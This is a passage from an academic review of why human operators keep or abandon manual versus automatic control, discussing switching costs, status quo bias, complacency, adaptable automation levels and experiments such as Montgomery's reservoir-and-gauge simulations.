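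Performance did not differ significantly between the 30 seconds before a transition and the 30 seconds after it. In this study, switching therefore took extra effort but caused no measurable loss of points. The evidence for that effort is mainly pupil size, which was an imperfect guide. Participants rated their workload at 51 per cent of their maximum with manual tracking and 37 per cent with automatic tracking, yet average pupil size did not differ significantly between the two modes. The ratings that Rowan reports from around the transitions also compare the modes, so they don't establish that the change itself was tiring.

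Switching may take less effort when operators choose it than it did in this study, where a timer imposed the changes. An operator who presses a key to switch knows the mode is about to change and can pick a quiet moment. In the study, 15 participants did not immediately notice that automatic tracking had begun, so part of the extra effort may have come from working out what had happened.

If some of that effort also follows a voluntary transfer, it belongs in both E and D, even if the switch itself is simple. Thirty seconds is a sixth of a three-minute situation but only a fortieth of a 20-minute one. In response to the results, Rowan added the transition to a computer model of workload as a separate task, with a demand of 7.6 compared with 11.3 for manual tracking. The 7.6 came from the software's standard ratings, so it reflects the same idea as Kirlik's argument but doesn't measure the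 effort of switching.

### A theorem about switching authority

The derivation above treats each transfer as a single decision. In *Flip Co-op*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2025) analysed a sequence of decisions in which a person and a machine share a goal and either may have control at each step. In *Flip-Team*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) developed this analysis into a theorem about when control should switch. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* applies the theorem to a simulated drone.

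Let Δ be the extra future cost of having the machine in control instead of the human. It is negative when the machine is the better choice. A takeover action by the human costs h, and the machine's part in an agreed transfer costs r. When the human has control, both must act to transfer it, so a transfer is worthwhile only if the machine's advantage, −Δ, is at least h + r.

When the machine has control, there are three options:

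- If nobody acts, nothing changes and there is no switching cost.
- If the human tries to override the machine, the attempt costs h and succeeds with probability p, for an expected net saving of pΔ − h.
- If both agree to transfer control, the change is certain and the net saving is Δ − h − r.

Overriding is better than doing nothing when Δ > h/p, and better than an agreed transfer when Δ < r/(1 − p). Both conditions can hold only if p is at least h/(h + r). Banik and Hovakimyan emphasise that control should change when the difference in cost passes a threshold, "not when the values cross".

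The drone simulation used h = 0.3 and r = 0.2, so the critical value of p is 0.6. If p is 0.7, the human should override once Δ reaches about 0.43. If p is 0.9, the threshold falls to 0.33. A human in control should hand over only when the machine's advantage reaches 0.5. So when p is 0.7, whoever has control should keep it while Δ is between −0.5 and 0.43.

The published rule needs a correction when p is below its critical value. It does not compare an agreed transfer with doing nothing, so it can recommend a transfer when doing nothing would be better. Adding that comparison gives a threshold of h + r, which is 0.5 in this example.

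The meaning of p also affects what the theorem can explain. In *Flip-Team*, Banik and Hovakimyan define it as the chance that an attempted override succeeds, which might be low because of a slow interface. *Principled Authority Switching* describes it as the human's propensity to override, which might be low because the person is tired or trusts the machine. The algebra fits the first meaning better, since p takes effect only after the human has decided to act. If p is instead the propensity to override, the theorem assumes some of the behaviour that switching costs are supposed to explain.

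The tests used simple mathematical controllers for both the human and the machine, and no people took part. In the drone simulation, the best switching policy had a total cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 for constant human control and 45.6 for constant machine control. A rule that switched whenever the drone's error crossed a fixed limit had a total cost of 55.3. It averaged fewer than one switch per run, against 1.8 for the best policy, so it did worse because its switches were badly timed.

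In a simulated lane-keeping task in *Flip-Team*, the best policy reduced the worst-case cost by only about 1 per cent compared with leaving the human in control throughout. The reduction depends on the numbers Banik and Hovakimyan chose, but it illustrates how little an operator may lose by never switching, even when an ideal operator would switch.

### Predictions and the problem of circularity

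If operators stay put because switching is a burden, they should do so less when a switch takes one key press, as in Montgomery's experiment. Even a modest advantage should then justify switching. Uncertainty or the effort of adjusting to a new mode could still make them somewhat reluctant. But if they kept their starting mode when the other was clearly and steadily better, status quo bias, a preference for the current arrangement as such, would be a more plausible explanation.

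Operators should also switch more readily when the situation will last longer, because they have more time to make up for what they lose by switching. Someone who expects 20 steady minutes should accept a smaller advantage per minute than someone who expects three. The comparison of trust with self-confidence does not explain this difference, so an experiment that varied only the expected duration could help separate the two accounts.

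The cost of switching does not easily explain what happened in Lee and Moray's failing plant, where most operators carried on by hand even though engaging the automation took no extra keystrokes. Starting to supervise a different controller in a crisis may take a great deal of mental effort, but the only evidence that the effort is so large is that the operators did not switch.

The main objection to this view is that it can be circular. If a researcher infers a high switching cost whenever people stay and a low one whenever they switch, the account can fit any behaviour and predicts nothing. Calling the margin in Gao and Lee's model a switching cost would be circular in the same way, because they chose the margin partly to fit the behaviour.

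But researchers can measure the cost of switching separately from the choice to switch. Kirlik's figure of 5 to 10 seconds came from the steps needed to engage the autopilot, and would have been the same if every pilot had used it. Psychologists have also studied the cost when people switch between two tasks they perform themselves. Monno, Spitzer and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of the Parameters for Cost Balancing in Self-Organized Task Switching*, describe earlier experiments in which the material for the other task was available at once, while the material for repeating the same task arrived later with each repetition. Participants had to choose between waiting and accepting the cost of a switch.

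Participants tended to switch when the wait had grown to about the size of their switch cost, and those with smaller switch costs switched more often. If switching tasks takes someone an extra 200 milliseconds and each repetition adds 50 milliseconds of waiting, the wait equals the switch cost after four repetitions. The delays were short, and participants switched between tasks rather than handing control to a machine, but the results show that a measured switch cost can help predict when people will switch.

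In a similar experiment with automation, a researcher could first tell operators when to change modes and record the time and points they lose by switching. The researcher would calculate E and D from those losses, then let the operators choose freely while a and T varied. If operators stayed put inside the calculated zone, that would support the view that they do so because of the switching losses. If they also stayed put well outside it, the researcher could not defend that view by assuming larger losses, because the losses had already been measured.

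Some drawbacks of switching, such as the effort of a transfer and the risk of a rare error, would still be hard to measure this way. Kirlik accepted that the penalty for delay was best treated as a rough indication of urgency, but argued that designers who lack such estimates usually fall back on intuition or expensive simulations. Kirlik also answered the objection that a model of ideal choices describes what operators should do rather than what they will do, arguing that long practice often brings skilled behaviour into line with the demands of a task without the operator calculating anything. This defence works better for experienced pilots than for students new to a simulated plant, who have had little time to learn what they lose by switching.

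## The view that operators stay without weighing the alternative

Operators may also stay in their current mode without weighing it against the alternative. They might have a status quo bias, preferring whichever mode they are already in, so the same person would keep manual control or automation depending on which they started with. Or they might have no preference and not think of switching because their attention is elsewhere. Asking operators whether they want to switch could separate these possibilities, because inattentive operators should then consider switching, while those who favour the current mode would choose to keep it.

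### Status quo bias

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, demonstrated the bias by giving 486 students hypothetical decisions. In one, students had to divide a highway commission's safety budget between cars and roads. Some chose among four divisions without being told which one the commission already used. Others were told which one it used and decided whether to keep it.

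Among students who saw the four divisions with none presented as current, 18 per cent chose to spend 70 per cent of the money on cars and 30 per cent on roads. When this was the commission's current division, 52 per cent kept it, and when another division was current, only 16 per cent switched to it. The effect was weaker for an even split, which 21 per cent chose when no division was current and 32 per cent kept when it was the current one.

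Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results of six such questions in two equations. If N is the share of people who choose an option when none is current, then:

- Share choosing the option when it is current = 0.17 + 0.83N
- Share choosing the option when another is current = 0.83N

The equations describe what would happen if 17 per cent of people always kept what they had and the other 83 per cent ignored which option was current. Suppose that 80 per cent of operators would choose manual control if they started afresh. If all of them began in manual control, 17 per cent would automate the task. If all began with it automated, 34 per cent would leave it that way. Starting with automation would therefore double its use, but two thirds of the operators who started that way would still take the task back.

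A bias of this size is too small to explain why operators almost never switch. Its effect might also fade with repetition. If operators had a separate 17 per cent chance of keeping the current mode regardless of the alternative at each opportunity to switch, the bias would still be holding only about one in 200 there after three opportunities. The effect would last only if the same people were affected each time. However, Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the bias to be stronger outside the laboratory, where people have habits and have invested in their current arrangement.

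### Loss aversion, regret and commitment

One of their explanations is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. People measure both from their present position. Suppose automating the gauges in Montgomery's experiment would gain a student 6 points on the reservoirs and lose 4 on the gauges. If losses count double, a student in manual control compares a gain of 6 with a loss that feels like 8, and keeps controlling the gauges manually. A student whose gauges are already automated compares a gain of 4 with a loss that feels like 12, and leaves them automated.

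Loss aversion therefore creates a range in which operators keep the current mode, much as switching costs do. But this range doesn't shrink when the situation is expected to last longer, because doubling the minutes doubles both the gains and the losses and leaves the result of the comparison unchanged. An experiment that varied only the expected duration could also help to separate loss aversion from switching costs.

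Regret may also play a part. Samuelson and Zeckhauser cite evidence that people regret a bad outcome more when it follows a new action than when it follows inaction. A pilot who engages the autopilot just before something goes wrong may feel worse than one who had left it on all along. Such regret would discourage operators from switching either to or from automation.

People can also become committed to their own past choices. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a lottery in which 27 people each held a football card and one card would win $50, so a fair price for a card was $1.85. People who were assigned a card asked $1.96 on average to give it up, while those who picked their own asked $8.67. If the same applies to automation, operators should be slower to take back a task they chose to hand over than one that a timer switched to automation.

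Commitment to a past choice cannot explain the budget result, because the students had not chosen the current division. But they may have assumed that the commission had a good reason for it, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser acknowledge. An operator whose plant starts in automatic mode could likewise take that mode as the designers' recommendation. Staying with it would then be reasonable given limited information, even though the starting mode had influenced the choice.

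### How well the bias holds up

The original tests were often too small to give precise results. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) estimated that these tests had, on average, a 57 per cent chance of detecting effects as large as those observed. They repeated four of the questions in a preregistered study with two online samples of just over 300 people each. They found status quo bias in three of the four, most strongly in the question about the highway budget.

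Xiao and colleagues found little sign of status quo bias in the fourth question, about the colour of a new car. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had reported a clear effect there, with 53 per cent keeping red when it was the current choice and 15 per cent changing to it from another colour. Xiao and colleagues point out that the buyer only has to tell the dealer to change the colour, and knows exactly what the result will be. In the other questions, participants could imagine drawbacks to switching that the description didn't rule out, such as having to make new friends after moving to a job at another college.

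If the bias is weak when a change is easy and its result is certain, an operator who can switch with one key press should show little of it. The comparison with car colours is imperfect, though, because the operator may be unsure how well the automation will perform.

Another of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments comes closer to persistence in automation, because participants chose the arrangement themselves and conditions then changed. Students leased aircraft for an airline for two years and could change the fleet between years at no cost. Some received a good economic forecast for the first year and a bad one for the second, and others received the reverse. In the version designed to give the clearest test, 62 per cent of those who received the bad forecast first leased a large fleet for that year, compared with 79 per cent of those who received it after a good one.

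The 79 per cent would have looked like very strong attachment to the first year's choice if there had been no group that began with a bad forecast. Most of these students would probably have leased a large fleet anyway, and the earlier choice seems to have added about 17 percentage points. In a simpler version, about four fifths or more of the students kept the same fleet, but the order of the forecasts had no statistically significant effect on what they leased. Samuelson and Zeckhauser stress that "status quo inertia is not itself evidence of status quo bias". Two of the four versions showed no significant effect, so the evidence for persistence after a free choice is weaker than that from the budget question.

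### Adopting automation at work

Research on status quo bias in automation has mainly studied whether people accept a new tool. *Old Ways or New Bots* (2025) examines robotic process automation, in which software does routine office work by operating other programs through the same screens a person would use. The researchers recruited 150 people with links to non-profit organisations and randomly assigned them to read general information about the software, a success story, both or neither. Participants then rated the software and their willingness to use it.

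People who saw larger net benefits, or felt more in control of the change, expected the software to perform better and to be easier to use. Loss aversion was not significantly related to either expectation. The success story slightly raised people's estimates of the net benefits, while the general information had no significant effect on any of the attitudes it was meant to change.

These results do not show whether people favoured their existing methods because they were the existing methods. The researchers randomised the texts but not the method people already used, so no group started with the software and could choose to go back to working by hand. Net benefits and control are also reasonable concerns, so someone who rejects software because it seems to offer little isn't necessarily biased.

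Adopting a tool also differs from switching modes during a task. An office may spend months on the change, and employees may fear for their jobs. An operator can press a key to hand over the gauges and take them back several times in an hour. In the same researchers' interviews at a municipal energy supplier, one employee described weeks of meetings to document every step of a process before the software could take it over. Reluctance to repeat that work is a response to the large effort of switching, so it is weak evidence about reluctance to press a key.

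### When attention has left the task

Samuelson and Zeckhauser always listed the alternatives in their questionnaires, but they note that in daily life people may not recognise that they have a choice. An operator who has stopped thinking about an automated task is in this position, and will leave it automated even if they are only weakly attached to the current mode.

Human-factors researchers use "complacency" to mean monitoring automation less closely than the situation requires. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental evidence, complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people using an imperfect decision aid miss problems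 it fails to flag or follow its wrong advice. It concludes that attention plays a central role in both complacency and automation bias.

In Montgomery's experiment, a lapse could begin when both reservoirs start to drain and the student hands the gauges over to the computer. The student then gives the reservoirs the attention that the gauges used to get. Because the computer resets the gauges reliably, nothing about them draws the student's attention back. By the time the reservoirs are steady again, the student may have stopped thinking about the gauges, and so leaves them automated without deciding to.

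Research on complacency explains why operators neglect an automated task while they are busy with others. It explains less well why they leave the task automated once the other work has eased and they have attention to spare. Complacency can explain this persistence only if the neglect outlasts the busy period, or if the operator is still busier than an observer realises. Missing a fault is also different from forgetting to take back a task that the machine is doing well.

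Operators can lose awareness of the system's state as well as interest in it. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. They use the case to illustrate misplaced trust, but trust in the system would hardly have stopped the crew from correcting a course they knew to be wrong. A record of transfers would show that the crew left navigation to the automation for a whole day, but not that they were unaware of the reason to take it back. The mode errors in Montgomery's data suggest a briefer loss of awareness of the same kind.

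Inattention more easily explains why people leave a task automated than why they keep doing it by hand, since manual work forces an operator to attend to the task. But operators can be so absorbed in manual work that they never think of handing it over. This might be why most operators carried on by hand in Lee and Moray's failing plant.

If operators stay only because they don't think of switching, the effect should fade with time. Suppose an operator has automated a task, would take it back if they thought about it, and has a 10 per cent chance of thinking about it each minute. The probability that the task is still automated is 0.9 raised to the number of minutes, which gives 73 per cent after three minutes, 35 per cent after ten and 12 per cent after 20. A researcher who ended the session after three minutes could easily mistake this delay for a lasting preference.

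### Operators with several levels to choose from

The largest body of evidence on how often people adjust automation comes from experiments that let them do more than turn it on or off. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) pools five such experiments, in which 154 people worked with a computer simulation of a complex work environment and could choose among up to six levels of automation. About 95 per cent clearly preferred one level and used it more than half the time. Most rarely switched levels, and usually made small changes when they did. Participants strongly preferred intermediate levels to levels near either end of the scale.

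In a similar experiment, 40 people trained for three hours on a simulated process-control system with six levels of automation, then used it for another two and a half hours. Most rarely switched levels. They tended to choose one that handled most tasks for them but left them the authority to decide, similar to level 5 on Sheridan's scale.

During the test in that experiment, the automation was completely reliable for some participants and 60 per cent reliable for others. Those with the less reliable system performed worse and had less confidence in themselves. Those with the fully reliable system showed complacency, which fits the idea that people gradually pay less attention to automation that gives no trouble. The automation's reliability during training had little effect on performance or complacency.

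People who rarely switch may still remember that they can. Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann ran two online studies, one with 93 novices and the other with 126 air traffic controllers. Some participants had automation that supplied information, some had automation that supported decisions, and others could switch between the two. Those who could switch rarely did, yet having the option could increase their sense of autonomy. This suggests that they remembered the option, although questions about autonomy might have reminded them of it.

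### Preference or inertia

Operators with no preference between levels could produce the 95 per cent figure if they seldom switched, so it does not prove that operators know which level suits them. If operators changed level once in a session, at a random moment, all of them would spend more than half the time on a single level, except any who switched exactly halfway. If they changed twice at random moments, each time to a level they hadn't used before, three quarters would, and if they changed three times, half would. A group in which four fifths changed once and the rest changed twice would match the 95 per cent.

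Rare switching does not show that an operator has failed to weigh the alternative, because an operator who has found the right level has no reason to leave it while conditions stay much the same. Small adjustments are also ambiguous, since they could come from people fine-tuning a level they like or from people reluctant to move far from where they are. For example, Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that when Harvard University employees changed health plans between 1984 and 1985, 466 of the 770 transfers were to a cheaper version of the plan the employees already had.

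The popularity of intermediate levels is harder to explain by inertia alone, because people who tend to stay where they are would end up in the middle only if they started there or moved there early and stopped. Differences between individuals also suggest that people choose levels by preference. In *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019), some participants could choose among four levels of automation while doing visual and auditory detection tasks. Those who scored lower on attentional control, the ability to direct one's own attention, preferred higher levels.

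If people simply stayed where they started, their levels would not vary with attentional control in this way. Inertia could still play some part, for example if everyone began at a high level and people with better attentional control moved away from it more readily. A real preference may also be a poor one. Participants performed better with a fixed level that the researchers assigned than when they could choose, perhaps because they chose badly or because choosing took attention away from the detection tasks.

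Assigning the starting level at random would separate preference from inertia. Samuelson and Zeckhauser did something similar with a question about sharing water between a town and its farmers during a drought. Students who read that the town had previously received 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet allocated it an average of 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 respectively. A 200,000 acre-foot difference in the starting point therefore led to a 47,000 acre-foot difference in the average allocation, slightly less than a quarter as much.

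If the same fraction held for automation, operators who started at levels 1 and 6 would end up a little over one level apart. The two groups would converge if operators chose purely by preference, and would stay five levels apart if inertia were complete. As with two modes, the test would be convincing only if switching took almost no effort. Some operators in each group could also be required to confirm or change their level every few minutes. If the gap were smaller among them, that would suggest that lapses of attention had been keeping the groups apart.

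Operators' choice of intermediate levels of automation, whatever the reason for it, is evidence against the idea that people hand over everything as soon as they can. The 154 participants could have used the highest level available but mostly did not. The 40 people in the similar experiment gave up much of the work but kept making the decisions themselves.

An experiment with only two modes can make operators with similar preferences look very different. Suppose automation could range from level 1, where the operator does everything by hand, to level 6, where everything is automated, but the system offers only those two levels. If operators pick the level nearer to their preference, one who would like level 4 picks level 6, and one who would like level 3 picks level 1. Neither has any reason to switch afterwards, so one seems unwilling to do the task and the other unwilling to give it up,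 although their preferences differ by only one level.

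## What changes when the machine makes the first move

The same operator can look unwilling to give up a task in one system and unwilling to resume it in another, depending on whether they or the computer start the transfer. Montgomery had each student use several versions of the reservoir and gauge simulation that differed in this respect. When students made every transfer themselves, they mostly kept the gauges. The gauges stayed automated for almost three times as long when the computer took them over and left it to the students to take them back.

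### Five ways of transferring the gauges

For the first experiment, Montgomery tested 20 students and kept the 17 who responded quickly enough and finished a trial run with a score above zero. They came back for a training session and six experimental sessions. The experiment covered every combination of five switching methods and three levels of difficulty, with and without a time limit on responses. Up to 6 units of water drained from a reservoir at once at the lowest difficulty, and up to 18 at the highest. Every student used every method, so differences between the methods can't have come from differences between people.

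In the student-controlled version, the gauges switched between manual and automatic control only when the student pressed the key. In two one-way versions, the computer took over the gauges when performance slipped, and the student decided when to take them back. In two two-way versions, the computer also returned the gauges when performance recovered. A tone and a change in the mode display signaled each transfer the computer made.

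The one-way and two-way versions each had two kinds of trigger. The reservoir trigger automated the gauges when a water level passed its limit. The combined trigger also automated them when the student missed more than 10 per cent of gauge events, or was unusually slow to click the red bar on four screen updates in a row.

Montgomery measured time in automation by counting screen updates. The bar turned red after 0.8 seconds on average, and students took about another 1.5 seconds to click it, so an update usually lasted a little over two seconds. These are the results of the first experiment, with the two triggers averaged together:

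| Who made the transfers | Updates in automation | Gauge events caught | Mode errors per 100 automated updates | Points | Points with the computer's resets credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student made all of them | 18.7 | 86% | 1.4 | 1,714 | 1,872 |
| Computer automated, student took back | 52.9 | 93% | 6.1 | 1,469 | 1,901 |
| Computer made all of them | 30.1 | 87% | 9.4 | 1,588 | 1,860 |

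Montgomery attributes the better gauge detection to heavier use of automation, so the improvement does not show that students watched the gauges more carefully. Having less to do also did not improve their control of the reservoirs. The methods did not differ significantly in how often a level passed its limit or in the number of emergency resets.

The students had a clear incentive to take the gauges back. There were 0.42 gauge events per update on average, and a student in manual control earned 20 points for resetting a gauge and lost 20 for missing an event. A student who caught 86 per cent of events gained about 6 points per update by controlling the gauges, and nothing by leaving them to the computer. At that rate, students in the one-way versions would have missed out on about 200 points over their 34 extra automated updates, which is most of the 245-point difference from the student-controlled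 version.

Montgomery had told the students about this incentive. They mostly kept control of the gauges when they controlled every transfer, but did so much less when the computer made the first move. Leaving the gauges automated seems less odd if the students cared about how well the whole system ran. When the computer's resets also earn points, the averages for the three arrangements differ by only about 40 points. Leaving the gauges automated therefore lowered the students' own scores without making the system perform worse.

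### How much of the time was persistence

The computer may have taken the gauges more often than students handed them over, so the difference between 18.7 and 52.9 updates does not show that students were slower to take back a task the computer had automated. If every spell lasted nine updates, two handovers by students and six by the computer would produce roughly these totals.

Comparing the one-way and two-way versions is more informative, because the computer used the same triggers to automate the gauges in both. Montgomery does not list the automated time for each trigger separately in the text, but the adjusted points allow an estimate. The adjustment added 20 points for each of the 0.42 gauge events expected per automated update, or 8.4 points per update. Dividing the points added by 8.4 gives these approximate averages:

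| Trigger | Student took the gauges back | Computer returned the gauges |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoirs only | 43 | 17 |
| Combined | 60 | 48 |

The estimates don't exactly match the averages Montgomery reports, but they are close enough to show the pattern. With the reservoir trigger, the gauges stayed automated for about 26 updates longer when the student had to take them back. More frequent takeovers are unlikely to explain this, because the computer could not take gauges it already had, and so had fewer opportunities when automation lasted longer. The students must usually have waited longer to take the gauges back than the computer would have waited to return them.

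Twenty-six updates took about a minute of a monitoring period that lasted less than ten minutes. If that minute was a single delay, the student left the gauges automated well after the reservoirs had settled. If it was 13 delays of two updates, each lasted less than five seconds, hardly longer than a careful student might need to check that the water was steady. Montgomery counted time in automation but not the delay before each return, so the totals fit both cases.

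Montgomery and Gronert's 1999 pilot study leaves the same uncertainty. It had four versions, in which the gauges became automated depending on performance on the reservoirs, performance on the other tasks, both combined, or the operator's own judgement. The combined trigger produced the best reservoir control and event detection. Montgomery took the heavy use of automation as a sign of persistence, but frequent takeovers by the computer could account for some of that use.

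### Why students might have left the gauges automated

Some students may have taken the gauges back promptly and then lost them to the computer again. The combined trigger allowed students to miss no more than 10 per cent of gauge events, but students in the student-controlled version missed 14 per cent, so a student performing at an ordinary level could have set it off repeatedly. This helps explain why the combined trigger kept the gauges automated for so long even when the computer was responsible for returning them. It doesn't explain the extra minute with the reservoir trigger, which didn't depend on missed gauge events.

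Expecting to lose the gauges again could also have discouraged students from taking them back. Taking them back was worth about 6 points per update, but only until the computer took them again. If a student expected that to happen after two updates, the gain would be about 12 points, less than the value of one gauge reset. To get it, the student would have to press the key, start watching four more markers and then adjust to another takeover, so an operator who weighed the effort of switching might sensibly decline.

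A record of individual transfers would distinguish these two possibilities. It would show many short spells of automation for students who kept losing the gauges, and a few long ones for students who had given up. Discouragement should also be weakest with the reservoir trigger at the lowest difficulty, because water levels were past their limits on only about 7.5 updates per period. A student who took the gauges back could then expect to keep them for a while.

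Overload is another possible explanation, because the computer took over the gauges when students were struggling. A student trying to save a reservoir has good reason not to press a key that would add work. *Adaptive Automation As A Task Switching And Task Congruence Challenge* (2011) found that switches made by adaptive automation harmed performance when task demand was high and helped when it was low, so waiting for a calmer moment could have been sensible.

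In the versions where the computer made transfers, time in automation rose with difficulty, from 33 updates at the lowest level to 50 at the highest. But harder work would also have set off the triggers more often, whatever students did afterwards. In the student-controlled version, difficulty had no significant effect on time in automation. Automation also appears to have freed some of the students' attention. They clicked the red bar in an average of 1.38 seconds in the one-way version with the combined trigger, and 1.50 seconds in the student-controlled version. Overload may explain why students didn't take the gauges back immediately, but it is a weaker explanation for any delay that continued after they had recovered.

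Students could also have lost track of the mode. A student who thought the gauges were still under manual control would see no need to take them back, and would press a key for most gauge events. At the detection rate in the student-controlled version, such a student would make about 36 presses per 100 updates. Students in the one-way versions made about 6 per 100 while the gauges were automated. By this rough calculation, they were mistaken about the mode for about a sixth of the automated time.

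The true share could be larger, because the computer was resetting the gauges, which left fewer markers above the line to prompt a mistaken key press. Counting mode errors would also miss students who had stopped thinking about the gauges, since they would have pressed nothing. Confusion about the mode probably accounts for some of the automated time, but these figures give little reason to think it accounts for most.

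### When the computer signals and the student decides

Montgomery's second experiment replaced the two-way versions with signalled ones. The computer sounded a tone when it calculated that the gauges should pass from the student to the computer or back, but they did not switch until the student pressed the key. If the student ignored the tone and performance stayed past the criterion, further signals followed. With each one, the mode display changed colour, from white to blue, then green, yellow and red.

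Montgomery tested 22 students and kept 18. They used the student-controlled version, two one-way versions and two signalled versions, at medium and high difficulty. All the computer's transfers and signals now depended on the combined measure of performance. In one version of each pair, the computer acted as soon as performance crossed the threshold. In the other, it waited until performance had declined for two more updates.

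The gauges were automated for an average of 20.5 updates in the student-controlled version, 62.8 in the one-way versions and 39.4 in the signalled versions. Students caught 86, 95 and 90 per cent of gauge events respectively. The large difference between the student-controlled and one-way versions appeared again with a new group of students.

In the signalled versions, students also pressed the key for every transfer, yet the gauges spent about twice as long in automation as in the student-controlled version. Some students who kept manual control of the gauges without a signal must have been willing to hand them over when prompted. That counts against the idea that they kept control only because they firmly preferred it. They may not have thought of pressing the key, or may have taken the signal as evidence that automation would help.

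Students may also have felt pressured to hand over the gauges. If they refused, they got more signals and the display turned towards red, so pressing the key may have been the easiest way to stop this. A single offer that was easy to dismiss would better test whether they wanted to hand over the gauges.

The gauges also spent less time automated in the signalled versions than in the one-way versions. Students may have refused some suggestions to automate, or they may have taken the gauges back when the computer suggested it. Only the second explanation would show that a reminder leads people to leave automation sooner. The average time in automation cannot distinguish the two, because it combines accepted suggestions, refused ones and delays. The colour of the display at each key press would have shown how many signals a student had ignored.

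Mode confusion is unlikely to explain the difference between the one-way and signalled versions, because mode errors did not differ significantly between them. In the first experiment, these errors were more common in the two-way versions than in the one-way versions. Montgomery suggests that making the transfer themselves helped students in the signalled versions keep track of who had the gauges.

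Automation was also used less when the computer waited for a continued decline before acting, with the average across the one-way and signalled versions falling from 57.3 updates to 45.0. Points rose from 1,377 to 1,577, while the share of gauge events caught fell only from 93.1 to 91.5 per cent. The quicker trigger had apparently been automating the gauges during brief lapses that students could have recovered from by themselves. The scoring rules had again favoured manual control, and when Montgomery credited the computer's resets, the differences in points were no longer statistically significant.

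A time limit on responses had the opposite effect, raising the average number of automated updates from 43.8 to 58.5. Students under time pressure may have been slower to take back control of the gauges or more willing to accept a suggestion to automate. They may also have made more of the errors that prompted the computer to act.

### Deciding is a task in itself

When operators decide every transfer, they must keep judging whether it is a good moment to switch while doing everything else. The time they spend in automation does not reveal this burden. To measure it, researchers need to separate deciding from the transfers that result. They can do this through yoking, which means recording when one person chooses to switch and imposing the same schedule on another.

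*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, reports two experiments that used yoking. Each experiment had 40 students, and the analysis included 36 of them. The students tracked a moving circle with a joystick, managed fuel and watched for failures in an automated monitoring system. Only the tracking task switched between manual and automatic control.

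In the second experiment, half the students could press the space bar whenever they wanted the computer to take over tracking for ten seconds. Each of the others received the schedule that one of these students had chosen, and could not change it. Those who chose rated their workload at 73.5 out of 100, compared with 60.5 for the others. Those who chose also managed the fuel less accurately, with an average error score of 183 compared with 128.

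Bailey and colleagues conclude that watching one's own performance and deciding when to automate is an additional task. This is convincing because the yoked students had just as much automation, but at moments chosen to suit someone else. An operator who rarely switches may therefore be avoiding the work of deciding whether to switch, as well as the work of switching. That would encourage operators to stay in manual control, and also to leave automation on if the system let them.

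The ten-second limit probably made the burden heavier than it would be with an ordinary autopilot. A student who wanted a minute of automatic tracking had to press the space bar six times. Students who automated more often also tracked less accurately and reported higher workload, but switching may not have caused the difficulty, because students who found tracking hard would have had more reason to turn on the automation.

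In the first experiment, the students had no such decisions to make. Scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity, and a computer calculated an index of engagement from the relative strength of different frequencies. Changes in the index switched the tracking task between manual and automatic control. Yoked students received another person's schedule of switches. The groups did not differ significantly in workload or in performance on the three main tasks, so matching the switches to a person's own brain activity brought little measurable advantage. Students with the brain-based system reported lower workload, at 58.6, than those who used the space bar, but the two groups did not differ significantly on any other measure.

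An earlier series of flight-simulation experiments, from the early 1990s, found some advantage in operator control. In one experiment, participants could automate tracking for two minutes at a time during two 20-minute sessions. In two other sessions, the computer made each transfer after an on-screen warning. The researchers again used yoking. In preliminary results, automation slightly reduced performance under both arrangements, but less so when participants chose the transfers. Performance got worse as the number of switches increased.

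The participants were willing to hand tracking over to the automation, making between 3 and 10 switches per session. The most frequent user had tracking automated for about half the session if that count includes the automatic returns to manual control, and for nearly all of it if not. But each automated period ended automatically after two minutes, so the experiment could not show whether people would have taken tracking back themselves.

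Two related experiments in the series tested the effect of returning a task to operators who were supervising an automated monitoring system that missed some faults. Participants who spent ten minutes monitoring by hand then detected about 60 per cent of the faults the system missed in the next ten minutes of automation, compared with about 30 per cent for those whose monitoring had stayed automated. A spell of manual work can therefore make a person a better supervisor afterwards. Someone who never takes a task back may lose this benefit, which a comparison of present performance leaves out.

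In the follow-up, the computer returned monitoring to some participants only if they had been detecting fewer than 57 per cent of the faults, and one group could override the return. Early results showed benefits similar to those in the previous experiment, and no group did clearly better than the others. If most people in the override group had refused the return, they would have missed the manual practice and probably its benefits, so the results weakly suggest that people will take a task back when the computer proposes it. However, the researchers had not finished the analysis and gave no count of refusals.

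A suggestion from the computer may combine some advantages of both arrangements, since the operator no longer has to watch for the right moment but can still refuse. Clamann (2003) tested this in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* with 40 people who performed an air traffic control task while monitoring a gauge. Their performance on the gauge determined when the computer would suggest or impose a change in the automation of the main task. Participants who used automation did the main task better during automated periods when the computer had suggested the change than when it had imposed it.

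Clamann had expected suggestions to be a burden when the automation helped with demanding mental work such as making decisions, but found no evidence of this. The result could still reflect a selection effect. If participants accepted suggestions mainly when they were ready for automation, the automated periods they chose would have gone better than imposed ones even if consent made no difference.

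### Army pilots who could refuse the offer

The most recent comparison, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), tested 24 experienced US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The pilots had to respond to warning lights, retune radios, track a target and manage fuel, and a computer could take over any of these tasks. The computer estimated their workload from the combination of tasks in progress. When the estimate rose above an upper threshold, it selected the task whose automation would reduce the workload most. When the estimate fell below a lower threshold, it selected a task for the pilot to resume.

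In the voluntary condition, the computer only made suggestions. A task's switch turned red to suggest automating the task and green to suggest taking it back, and the pilot could do either or neither. In the forced condition, the computer transferred tasks in both directions, and the pilot could not start or reverse a transfer. Each pilot flew four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of handover (voluntary or forced) and display (transparent or opaque). The transparent display showed the estimated workload and the thresholds and gave the pilot some influence over the computer's decisions, while the opaque display showed only the switches.

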